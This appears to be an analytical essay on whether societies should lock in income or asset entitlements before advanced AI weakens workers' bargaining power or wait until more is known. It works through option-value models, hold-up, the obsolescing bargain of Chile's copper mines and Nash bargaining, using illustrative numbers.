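# Securing Human Entitlements Before or After Advanced AI: Locking In Too Early Versus Waiting Too Long

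## What is being decided, and why the timing is disputed

Advanced AI may come to do most of the work that people are now paid to do. If that happens, people will need claims on what the economy produces that do not depend on having a job. Politicians, economists, philosophers and AI companies have proposed many such claims, from monthly cash payments to free public services to shares in the AI companies themselves. They disagree about which is best and when to act. A society that settles the terms soon must do so without knowing what the new economy will look like, but if it waits to find out, most people may by then have very little bargaining power.

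### How income reaches people now

Most households live on wages. In every fifth of the US income distribution, labour income makes up most of the average household's income before taxes and means-tested benefits, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). Capital income (returns on assets and gains from selling them) matters more for the top 1 percent. Even people without a job often live on benefits that earlier wages paid for, because social insurance programmes such as Social Security typically collect contributions from workers or employers and tie eligibility to them.

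Worldwide, workers receive 52.3% of income, and the owners of land, machines, buildings and patents receive the rest. The figure comes from a 2024 report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, covered by the newspaper Business Recorder. Workers' share has been shrinking slowly. In UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024), the ILO's Steven Kapsos said that output per hour rose 58% from 2004 to 2024, while labour income rose 53%.

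The American decline is steeper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the latest figure in a series that goes back to 1947. The newsletter Popular Information compared it with 63.9% in early 2000. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a different measure from the Commerce Department, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. Because the measures differ, the gap between the two figures does not represent a three-point fall in three months. Much of the decline came before today's AI systems existed, so the figures do not show that AI caused it. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, output grew 1.7% in the second quarter while hours worked grew 0.3%, and early effects of AI are one of several possible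 reasons.

Public debate has moved faster than that evidence. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI could disrupt labour markets more, and for longer, than earlier technologies did (WBOC). Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public stake in AI companies, and sixteen Nobel laureates had warned that AI could displace workers (Schena, 2026). Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the stock of leading AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). In one survey, 69% of Americans backed a 50% handover of stock (Stanciuc, 2026). A September bill would tax AI tokens to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, to a fund that might make direct payments to people.

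### Entitlement, leverage, fallback, lock-in

An entitlement is a claim to income, assets or services that a person holds without having to work for it. For example, Alaska's Permanent Fund, which the state built from oil revenue, pays residents a dividend whether or not they have jobs. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, according to the text of Senator Sanders's bill, so a person can hold a secure claim without knowing what it will be worth next year.

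Leverage is the power to obtain terms in a bargain through what one side can withhold or impose. Bus drivers who strike have leverage because people in the city need them to get to work. If driverless buses already run the routes, the drivers lose that leverage because a strike no longer keeps anyone from getting to work.

A fallback is what each side gets if no agreement is reached or an agreement lapses. Someone with a dealer's offer of $5,000 for their car will not sell it to a neighbour for $4,000. Automation changes fallbacks as well as leverage. A walkout today leaves an employer with an idle workplace, but an employer with capable machines could keep operating with little change except to its payroll.

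Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to change for a long time. One example is the side of the road on which a country drives. Sweden switched sides in 1967, but this took years of preparation, and hardly any country would do it now. Few people resent this example, and lock-in is not always bad. With entitlements, people may disagree about whether the same law should be locked in. A pensioner may want a pension law to be hard to abolish, while a taxpayer who thinks its formula is foolish may want it to be easy to change.

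### The two errors

Acting too early can lock in a bad rule. A legislature might promise every adult a fixed dollar amount each month for life, but that amount may look meager if AI multiplies output tenfold, and it may not cover the rent if most of the new wealth goes into housing. The legislature could instead hand out shares in today's leading AI companies, but those may not be the leading ones in fifteen years.

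An early rule can also entrench whoever holds wealth and power when it is written. Even if everyone's motives were good, a treasury that owned half of the current leading AI companies would have a reason to keep newcomers out, because it would lose money whenever one displaced them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, goes further and suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. This suspicion is hard to test.

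If people act too late, they may know exactly what they need and have excellent designs for providing it, but still be unable to get it. Their work would no longer be scarce, so they would gain nothing by withholding it. They would depend on the goodwill of those who own or control the machines, who might be generous but could not be forced to provide anything.

### The case for acting early

Saffron Huang studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, and Sam Manning is a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their argument in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* is more about power than money. They criticize the popular plan of letting AI create wealth first and sharing it afterwards. One version of this plan is universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Another is the "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies pledge to give up some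 of their profits if they capture too large a share of the economy.

Huang and Manning object that large-scale redistribution becomes necessary only after wealth has concentrated, when the owners may be strong enough to escape meaningful taxation and citizens too weak to demand a share. They distrust even the Windfall Clause, which companies would sign early, because the payments would still come late. In their view, people need to hold something of value, not just a promise, before the owners of AI no longer need them.

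Their alternative is predistribution, which means spreading the resources that generate income before inequality sets in. They sketch two futures. In one, those who can automate at scale grow extremely rich, wages collapse along with prices, and most people live on UBI and hope nobody cuts it. In the other, people around the world have electricity, internet access, AI tools and the skills to use them effectively before advanced AI arrives. Some run businesses for a few hours a week and leave most tasks to AI agents.

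The two approaches differ partly in timing. Huang and Manning accept that UBI could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to buy technology and build their abilities, but they doubt it will come that early. The political will may not appear until labour markets collapse, when the people who most need the payment will be least able to insist that it be adequate or stable.

This rests on the claim that the powerful listen to other people because they depend on them. Employers have a reason to compromise with workers whose labor they need, and governments have a reason to answer to citizens whose taxes fund them. If AI generates most of the wealth and the state mainly hands out benefits, both reasons weaken.

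Huang and Manning mention the Medici, the robber barons and the pharmaceutical industry only in passing, as historical cases of the powerful rewriting rules on tax and wealth. The robber barons are an awkward example, because the United States amended its constitution in 1913 to allow a federal income tax, after their fortunes had formed. Huang and Manning's answer is that no tycoon of that age held the kind of power that AI may confer, and those tycoons also still needed workers.

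Norway is their better precedent. When oil companies found large reserves off its coast in the 1960s, the government asserted its rights over the oil. It now taxes oil profits at 78% and puts the money into a fund that supports social spending. But the oil was under Norway's own seabed, and no government has as clear a claim to software that private companies wrote. As a partial substitute, Huang and Manning suggest that companies could hand over equity in proportion to the publicly funded research and infrastructure they used.

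In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, the economists Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that it may be "too fatalistic" to worry that support for people will not outlast the value of their labour. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people do.) They note that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people, whose labour the market values little. They also describe how the taxes behind such support can be enforced. When one rich person cheats on taxes, the other taxpayers in effect organise against the cheat, because their taxes fund the courts that force payment. Nothing in principle stops this arrangement from lasting.

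The transfers are strong evidence that something besides usefulness to employers protects people. They are weaker evidence about a world in which almost nobody's labour is worth much, because today's pensioners vote alongside tens of millions of workers who expect to be pensioners themselves. Trammell and Ho grant that one might reasonably want a firmer guarantee.

### The case for keeping options open

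In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill starts from the broader question of how society should approach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Incomes are only a small part of that question. A viatopia is an intermediate state from which a society can still reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education keeps careers open.

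MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopianism means choosing an ideal end state and aiming for it. Its record is poor because generation after generation has felt sure what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. Protopianism, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time without an overall vision. MacAskill has some sympathy for it but thinks it will fail when many huge problems arrive together and somebody has to rank them.

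This reasoning counts against both locking in entitlements too early and waiting too long. A complete and permanent scheme of payments and shares, drawn up now, would be a small utopia, while waiting for mass unemployment and then patching the benefit system would be protopianism. MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, "preserving optionality" so that many futures stay possible, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that keep those futures open.

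Those last two conditions are in tension, because keeping most things changeable seems to require making a few things hard to change. MacAskill, who calls the list provisional, does not say which things. A secure income is a plausible candidate, since a person who cannot pay for food has few options to preserve. A detailed formula for dividing the profits of AI companies is less plausible. The hiking analogy also leaves out a risk of waiting. The hikers lose little by climbing the hill first, but while a society keeps its options open, some of its members may take control of its resources.

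### Three questions in place of one

People tend to treat three decisions as one: when to agree, how much to fix, and how hard the agreement should be to change. This makes the dispute look more like a straight choice than it is. Huang and Manning mostly address the first decision, while MacAskill's essay bears more on the other two, and a reader can accept much of both. The table separates the three decisions for four broad approaches.

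| Approach | When to agree | How much to fix | How hard to change | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full settlement now | Before AI does most paid work | Amounts, assets and who pays | Very hard | The rule is bad, or it protects present winners |
| Wait and see | Afterwards | Whatever then looks right | Undecided | People have nothing left to bargain with |
| Early but minimal | Before | A guaranteed minimum only | Hard | The minimum becomes all that people ever get |
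| Early but revisable | Before | Possibly a full scheme | Fairly easy, by design | Owners later use their power to revise it away |

"Early but minimal" requires less foresight than a full settlement. Nobody can say in 2026 what share of AI profits would be fair in 2045, but people will presumably still need food, shelter and medical care. Because the promise is small, a society can make it very hard to repeal and still leave most other policy open to change. The weakness is that people would have to win anything above the minimum later, when they may no longer have the means to do so.

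"Early but revisable" allows for a more ambitious promise, on the understanding that some of it will prove wrong. Two such agreements can promise the same sum for the same number of years and still leave people in very different positions when the time comes to renegotiate, depending on what happens by default. In 2021 the United States expanded its child tax credit for a single year and sent out pandemic rebates. When both expired, average federal tax rates rose across the income distribution, and the Congressional Budget Office found the largest increase among the poorest fifth of households. Congress meant these emergency measures to be temporary, so letting them expire broke no promise. But because the money stopped by default, recipients had to get Congress to act again. Had the payments continued until Congress voted for something else, the burden would have fallen on those who wanted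 to end them.

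## What waiting is worth when the chance to bargain may vanish

Since the 1970s economists have studied similar choices, mostly about forests and factories, in which someone can take an irreversible step now or wait and learn more first. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, and it can be large enough to justify postponing a step that looks good today. The usual calculation assumes that whoever waits can still take the step later, but people who wait to negotiate over AI wealth may lose the chance to do so.

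### Where the value of waiting comes from

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800, which the firm can never get back, and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so a firm that builds now can expect a profit of $300.

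A firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price rises. It misses the first year's sale, and half the time it builds nothing, but its expected profit is $386 in today's money, $86 more than if it built now. The gain comes from avoiding a bad investment, because a factory selling $50 widgets would be worth only $550. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the missed sale would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

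The $86 depends on two conditions. The firm must be unable to recover its money, since otherwise it could build now and sell what it built if the price fell. It must also be able to build next year, since if it had to build now or never, it would build now.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had worked out the same idea for wilderness in 1974. A planner can preserve land this year and develop it next year, but cannot do the reverse. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

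Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the factory version into a general theory in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two theories are formally the same. In both, option value is E[max] − max[E], where E is the average over the possible outcomes. Someone who waits sees the outcome and picks the best action for it, so they get the average of the best results, E[max]. Someone who decides now must pick the one action that does best on average, which gives max[E]. E[max] cannot be lower than max[E], because a person who has seen the outcome can still pick the action they would have picked without seeing it.

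The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the difference with a forest that can be preserved or cleared. After waiting, clearing it brings 140 whether its ecological value turns out high or low, while preserving it brings 320 if the value is high and 60 if it is low. Someone who waits can therefore preserve the forest if its value is high and clear it if its value is low. The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices like this one, and it does not hold in general when people can choose any amount of development and the benefits are nonlinear.

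A permanent formula for dividing AI profits is a bit like the factory. It may be very hard to withdraw once millions of people and companies have planned around it, and nobody yet knows which formula will suit the economy it will apply to.

### When delay cannot be undone either

Climate policy is harder than the factory decision because waiting also does lasting damage. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two irreversibilities that favor opposite choices. A power company that installs expensive scrubbers cannot recover the cost if the pollution turns out to be less harmful than people feared, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act. An analyst who ignores either irreversibility will misjudge when to adopt a policy.

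According to Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, economists often find that sunk costs and political inflexibility matter more than irreversible environmental damage. The paper re-examines this result for cases with an avoidable tipping point. There is no particular reason to expect the same balance for entitlements, where a bad law and a loss of leverage may both be nearly impossible to reverse. Which of these should worry people more depends on how likely each is and how much they would lose.

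### An example with numbers

Suppose the economy could develop in two equally likely ways. Most of the new wealth might go to AI companies or to landowners, for example, and a rule designed for one case would fit the other badly. A rule is worth 100 to ordinary people in the case it fits and 40 in the other. If they lose their leverage before reaching an agreement, they get 10. These numbers are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

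Committing to either rule now yields 100 half the time and 40 half the time, or 70 on average. People who wait will find out which world they live in and can then get the rule that fits, provided they still have leverage. Call the chance of that q. Waiting yields

100q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 90q.

Waiting yields more on average than the 70 from locking in now only if q, the probability that leverage lasts, is greater than 2/3. If leverage is certain to last, waiting yields 100, and the option value is the full 30. If q is 1/2, waiting yields 55, so people who wait give up 15 on average for the chance to choose well.

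If the facts take five years to come in and the risk of losing leverage is the same each year, waiting is better only if that risk is below about 7.8% a year. If the facts take ten years, the risk has to be below about 4% a year.

A reader may think a fallback of 10 is too gloomy because, as Trammell and Ho point out, rich countries already support people whose labour the market values little. If the fallback were 40, as good as the badly fitting rule, waiting would be better whenever q exceeded 1/2. Over five years, that allows a risk of losing the chance to bargain of up to about 13% a year. The value of q has to be estimated separately, and it depends on how long employers and governments will need people.

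### Promises that may not last

So far we have assumed that the early rule always lasts. But the owners of AI might repeal or ignore it once nobody can stop them. Let k be the chance that an early rule survives the loss of leverage. If it doesn't, people get 10, as they would with no agreement.

Committing now still yields 70 on average if leverage lasts. If leverage is lost, it yields 70k + 10(1 − k), or 10 + 60k. Altogether, committing yields

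70q + (1 − q)(10 + 60k),

while waiting yields 100q + 10(1 − q), as before. Subtracting one from the other, waiting wins when 30q is greater than 60k(1 − q), or

q/(1 − q) > 2k.

The left side is the odds that people keep their leverage. The 30 is what they gain by choosing once they know the facts, and the 60 is the loss that a surviving rule prevents if they lose their leverage.

| Chance that an early rule survives (k) | Waiting wins if q exceeds | Highest yearly risk of losing leverage, over five years |
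|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 7.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 12.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 19.7% |

The less durable promises are, the weaker the case for hurrying. A rule that collapses as soon as people lose their leverage protects them only while they could have protected themselves anyway. But people who wait still do badly. If k is 0.25 and q is 0.4, waiting yields 46 and committing yields 43, both far below the 70 that a durable rule would bring. Huang and Manning's advice to give people something of value to hold, and not just a promise, is in effect a way to raise k. The history of pensions that workers won when labour was strong gives some idea of how high k might be.

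The calculation also assumes that nobody can improve the early rule, even people who still have leverage. According to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, reversibility is a matter of degree, and some steps are easier to undo than they first seemed. If people can replace the early rule with a better one once they know the facts, signing early yields 100q + (1 − q)(10 + 60k), which is never less than waiting yields. The case for waiting therefore depends on early rules being hard to improve.

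But if the public can easily rewrite a rule, the owners of AI may be able to as well. Suppose entrenching a rule raises its chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.9. By the same algebra, the flexible rule is better when q/(1 − q) is greater than twice the difference between those chances, which here is 1. So people should prefer the flexible rule if their leverage is more likely than not to last, and the entrenched one otherwise.

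### A floor now and the rest later

People could also sign a floor now, worth 30 on its own, and leave everything above it open. If leverage lasts, they learn the facts and reach the full 100. If not, they keep the 30. When both the floor and a full early rule are sure to last, this yields

100q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 70q,

which beats the full rule's 70 when q exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. Without the floor the threshold was 2/3. At q = 0.6, for example, plain waiting yields 64, a full rule yields 70, and a floor followed by waiting yields 72. The tolerable risk over five years rises from 7.8% to about 10.6% a year.

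Waiting with a floor does better still if the floor is more likely to survive than a full rule. That seems plausible, because a short promise of food and shelter has fewer clauses to attack than a formula for profits. If a full rule has a 50% chance of surviving and the floor has a 90% chance, waiting with a floor is better than the full rule whenever q exceeds about 0.29.

All this assumes that signing the floor doesn't reduce what people get later. But a floor might make them less willing to fight for the rest, or give the owners of AI an excuse to say that the matter is settled. Suppose the floor lowers the value of the final settlement from 100 to 90. Then a sure floor followed by waiting yields 30 + 60q. The full rule does better than this when q is below 2/3, and plain waiting does better when q is above 2/3. With these numbers, losing a tenth of the final settlement is enough that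 the floor is never the best choice.

### A general argument for a minimum

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, give a reason for minimums that doesn't depend on invented payoffs. They study someone who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. The person has a fixed sum to divide between spending now, c, and saving for later, s, and decides in advance which divisions to allow. Then a need for money arises, and nobody else can verify its strength, θ (theta).

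The best division, judged in advance, maximises θU(c) + W(s), where U and W measure the benefit of spending now and later. But when the time comes, the person maximises θU(c) + βW(s), where β is less than 1 and a smaller β means a stronger temptation. It would be best to allow every division if there were no temptation, and only one if there were no new information. If an outsider could verify the need, the person could sign a contract that released more money when the need was real.

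Amador and colleagues prove that when people are tempted to spend and have private information about their needs, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving that sometimes binds, as long as needs have an upper limit. They start from the fact that a tempted person with need θ makes the same choices as an untempted person with need θ/β. Suppose needs range from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8. A tempted person with a need of 1 acts as if it were 1.25, and that level of spending might be justified because some people really do have a need of 1.25. A tempted person with a need of 1.4 acts as if it were 1.75, which is more than anyone needs, so forbidding that much spending does no harm.

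The best minimum goes somewhat further than this. If every need in that range is equally likely, the formula sets a minimum that binds everyone with a need above 1. They all get the same allowance, which suits a true need of 1.25, the group's average. Some people with urgent needs get too little, but the plan prevents enough overspending to make up for it.

A minimum with complete freedom above it is the best possible plan only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) also never falls as θ rises towards the point where the minimum starts to bind. Here F(θ) is the share of cases with a need of θ or less, and f(θ) is the density of cases at θ. Roughly, larger needs must not become rare too abruptly. A 1% rise in θ may reduce the density by up to about 3% when β is 0.5, and by up to about 11% when β is 0.9, so the condition is easier to meet when temptation is mild. If the condition fails, the person can do better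 by also forbidding some of the choices in the middle. This leads to more saving in some cases and more spending in others, and it helps when enough cases move towards saving. Stronger temptation also calls for a higher minimum.

Amador and colleagues also apply the argument to governments. Citizens want some public spending, but the government wants more, and only the government will know how useful the services are. The best constitution then always limits spending, and under the same condition a simple cap is enough. Since total resources are fixed, a cap on government spending also sets a minimum for what is left to citizens.

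Something similar could be true of entitlements. Whoever runs the economy in 2045 will know far more about it than anyone does in 2026, but may care less about what ordinary people get. A floor would rule out ways of dividing the economy's output that no honest reading of the facts could support, and leave the rest open to later choice.

The analogy has limits. Savers can lock their money in an account until retirement, and in the model nobody can break the lock. A future government can open any account a society sets up, so the model takes k to be 1. Amador and colleagues also leave out transfers between people in different circumstances, though many entitlements are such transfers. They assume the total sum and the likelihood of each need are known, but the size of the AI economy is one of the main uncertainties. Their planner and spender are also the same person, so it seems fair to let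 the earlier judgement count. A legislature in 2026, however, has its own interests, and many of the people it would bind in 2060 have not been born.

Halac and Yared, who extend the analysis to governments whose shocks last from one year to the next, point out that no rule written in advance can cover every emergency. Audits could help. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, they found that if audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause, which lets the decision maker act freely up to the limit but exceed it only after an audit confirms the need. For instance, a government might have to convince an independent auditor that there was a real emergency before it paid less than the floor.

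### When nobody agrees on the odds

One sensible person might put q at 0.2 and another at 0.9, and no body of past cases would settle the disagreement. Researchers call this deep uncertainty. It means that people cannot just plug in a number for q, but waiting still has option value because, as the OECD notes, it may reveal something about the probabilities themselves.

Minimax regret is a decision rule that needs no probabilities. An option's regret in each scenario is how much less it yields than the best option would have. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. With the same payoffs as before, and early promises that are sure to last, the regrets are as follows.

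| Choice today | Regret if leverage lasts | Regret if leverage is lost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a full rule | 0 if it fits, 60 if not | 0 if it fits, 60 if not | 60 |
| Sign a floor of 30 and wait | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Wait | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Minimax regret favours committing now. The floor would rank first only if it were worth more than 40, the payoff from a badly fitting full rule. Max-min, which ranks options only by their worst payoffs (here 40, 30 and 10), gives the same order. However, max-min does not always overturn the standard theory. Bouglet and Vergnaud applied it to irreversible choices in *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* and got results similar to those of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, with important differences in size.

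Minimax regret would be a poor reason to rush if the danger were very remote, because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing leverage the same as an even chance. It also doesn't account for how durable promises are, so it would favor committing even if early rules nearly always collapsed, as long as a rule might survive. People who have even a rough estimate of q or k should probably use that estimate.

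Adaptive planning avoids some of this by making decisions in stages. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, describes one such method, using water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as an example. Planners list the measures they could take and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They then map which measures could follow which, and begin with those that keep good later options open. After that they monitor signposts, measurements that show when to prepare the next step. In a delta, these could include sea level and river flow.

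An adaptive plan for entitlements might start with a floor and keep larger measures drafted, using signposts such as the labour share or the number of jobs AI has taken over. The Dutch can still build a higher dike after the sea has risen, because they don't lose the ability to build. But when the labour share falls, people's bargaining power may fall with it. The plan therefore also needs signposts for bargaining power, and these must give warning while people can still act, unless the next step takes effect without a new vote.

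### Whether people will learn, and use what they learn

The case for waiting assumes that people will learn the facts and act on them. Fisher says that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns in the meantime. The worked example generously assumes that people who keep their leverage always find out which world they are in and choose the right rule. Five years from now, economists may still be arguing about whether AI or something else has lowered the labour share, and companies with a stake in the answer will be funding some of the arguments.

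Let r be the chance that people who still have leverage learn the facts and use them. Otherwise they choose no better than they would today and get 70 on average. Waiting then yields 10 + q(60 + 30r), which beats a durable early rule only if q exceeds 2/(2 + r). If r is 1, the threshold is 2/3, as before. If r is 1/2, it rises to 0.8, so over five years the risk of losing leverage must stay below about 4.4% a year. If r is 0, waiting cannot beat the early rule at any value of q.

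People may not know where the new wealth will end up until AI does most paid work, and by then few of them will be able to strike. In that case q is low even if their leverage lasts for decades, because they would learn the facts only as it ends. Learning the facts can also rule out some deals, which, according to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), are possible only while neither side knows who will come out ahead.

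Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whatever the planner decided. Some information about AI does arrive this way, since a country can watch wages and profits without passing any law. But Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and there the argument for waiting can disappear. Some questions about entitlements are closer to Charlier's case. A two-year trial of a basic income shows how people behave when they know the money will stop. Finding out whether they would retrain, start a business or leave work altogether if they could count on the money for life would require a promise they believed.

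## How the human side loses bargaining power

The calculations so far have left readers to supply the probability that people keep their leverage. Estimating that probability requires knowing where leverage comes from and how a once-essential partner becomes dispensable. Economists have studied this in contracts between companies, and then in deals between mining companies and governments.

### Paying first and bargaining later

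Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made an investment that cannot be withdrawn. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the $4,000 a day to pay off the press and the $1,500 a day to run it.

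Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would earn the owner only $1,000 a day after running costs. One other publisher could use it where it stands, but would pay only $3,500 a day. The first publisher can now plead poor sales and cut the payment to just above $3,500, and the owner will accept because the alternatives are worse. The owner then loses almost $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the loss could reach $3,000.

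The press owner can use the same tactic. A newspaper has to come out the next day, so the owner could invent a breakdown and demand more money. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and use a press anywhere in the country, generally don't. They build on the economist Oliver Williamson, who noted that someone may have many possible partners before signing a contract and very few afterwards.

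Better contracts help only up to a point, because courts are slow and nobody can foresee everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, imagine a contract for a fixed number of copies of a book, which then sells unexpectedly well. The contract says nothing about a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print more and can charge for agreeing. Grossman and Hart call such powers residual rights and define ownership as holding them. In their model, the two sides always renegotiate, and the second run goes ahead if it is worthwhile. But ownership affects who gets most of the gain, and people who expect a poor share invest less at the start.

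A law about AI income would be a very incomplete contract, since nobody in 2026 can list what AI will make possible by 2045. By Grossman and Hart's reasoning, the owners of the machines would decide whatever the law didn't cover. This gives some support to Huang and Manning's preference for assets over promises, because voting shares, unlike a promised payment, give their holder a say in matters nobody foresaw.

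Klein and colleagues add that companies often rely on the threat of lost future business to keep partners from cheating, which is cheaper than going to court. Workers have some of this protection now because an employer known for breaking promises finds it harder to hire, but that doesn't deter an employer who never expects to hire again.

### How Chile took over its copper mines

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern between governments and foreign companies, which became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a mine is built, the company can take its money and expertise elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Afterwards, the company cannot move the mine, everyone knows that it makes money, and local engineers have learned how to run it. The government then rewrites the terms because it no longer needs what the company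 brought.

Chile's copper industry is an example. In the early twentieth century, American companies built huge mines at El Teniente and Chuquicamata. Chile lacked the capital and methods to process such low-grade ore, and at first the state took only a small part of the profits. It then raised taxes repeatedly, and by the early 1950s they took more than half. The companies held back new investment, and in 1955 Chile cut their taxes to get it. The companies had regained some leverage because Chile again wanted something they had not yet supplied.

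In 1967 the Kennecott company sold the Chilean state 51% of its copper mine, El Teniente. It tried to protect its remaining stake by involving foreign banks and customers, who would also suffer if Chile seized the mine. In 1971 the Chilean congress voted unanimously to nationalise the big copper mines anyway. President Salvador Allende deducted "excess profits" going back to 1955, which wiped out the compensation for the largest mines. The military government that overthrew him later agreed to pay the companies some compensation, but it kept the mines. It also wanted foreigners to invest in new projects, so it offered them a fixed tax rate for ten years.

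Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, considered the evidence for this pattern strong in mining and oil. In data on 563 manufacturing subsidiaries of American companies in 49 developing countries, Kobrin found that relative bargaining power did shape the terms, but that companies did not automatically lose it over time. Governments could gain power where the technology was mature and the industry was not very integrated across borders. Where technology kept changing and global integration was spreading, the companies' power could even grow. Seizing an electronics factory, unlike seizing a copper mine, may leave a government with only last year's product. However, Vachani followed manufacturers in India over fifteen years and found that their bargains did obsolesce.

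### A formula for dividing the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for how two sides might divide what they can produce together. Suppose they can produce Y together, while the owners can get O without the workers and the workers can get W without the owners. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If both sides value money in the same straightforward way, each gets its fallback plus half the remaining gain, so the workers receive

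W + (Y − O − W)/2 = (Y + W − O)/2.

If owners and workers produce 100 together, but owners could produce only 20 alone and workers only 10, cooperation adds 70. If they split that gain equally, the workers get 10 plus 35, or 45. The table shows what happens as machines improve.

| Joint output | Owners alone | Workers alone | Workers get | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 45% |
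| 100 | 85 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 985 | 10 | 12.5 | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 10 | 80 | 8% |

In the second row, the workers are as skilled as before and the economy is just as rich, but the workers lose almost three-quarters of their income because the owners need them less. In the third row, output has grown tenfold and the workers get none of the increase. Even a union that captured the entire gain from cooperation would raise their income only from 12.5 to 15, because the owners will never pay more than the 15 that the workers add.

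In the last row, the workers' share is small, but they add 150 to output and are better off than they were at the start. Growth therefore helps them if it also increases what their work adds.

Under the same formula, an entitlement can raise the workers' share. Suppose the owners in the second row must pay the workers 30 whether or not they hire them. The owners' fallback drops to 55 and the workers' rises to 40, so the workers end up with 42.5, a gain of the full 30. This works only if the owners cannot avoid paying. The example also treats the workers as a single bloc, which gives them more leverage than an individual whom an employer can easily replace would have.

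### Who has already paid in

In one reading of the AI economy, ordinary people are in the same position as the mining companies. They wrote the text and code that AI companies train their models on, and they cannot withdraw what a model has already learned. Skilled workers correct the models' mistakes, and towns provide permits, land and tax breaks. If AI then takes over the work, people will already have supplied their part of the bargain and will have little left to withhold.

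On another reading, the AI companies are the ones who lose bargaining power. They are putting enormous sums into data centres that cannot be moved, and the host state can later raise their taxes or electricity prices. A company would probably pay rather than abandon the building.

A data centre gives its host government less bargaining power than a mine does. Its owner can move much of the computing work to another country without moving the building. The chips also lose value within years as better ones arrive, whereas copper in the ground does not become obsolete. A government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips and new models, probably from the companies it had just antagonised. Kobrin found that companies kept their bargaining power in industries with changing technology, which AI resembles. Host governments would gain power if AI technology matured or if the main host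 countries agreed on a common tax. The United States is in a stronger position than most hosts because many of the companies and their owners are there, as well as the data centres.

A state can also have leverage that its people lack. Chile's government won control of the country's copper, but for decades a law gave a tenth of the state copper company's export sales to the armed forces. Whether ordinary people would share in a government's victory over AI companies depends on who controls force and whether the treasury still needs taxes on wages, as well as on how easily capital can leave.

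### Economic leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. AI could remove that dependence without any AI system rebelling. Companies would replace workers because their competitors were doing so, and governments would automate for similar reasons.

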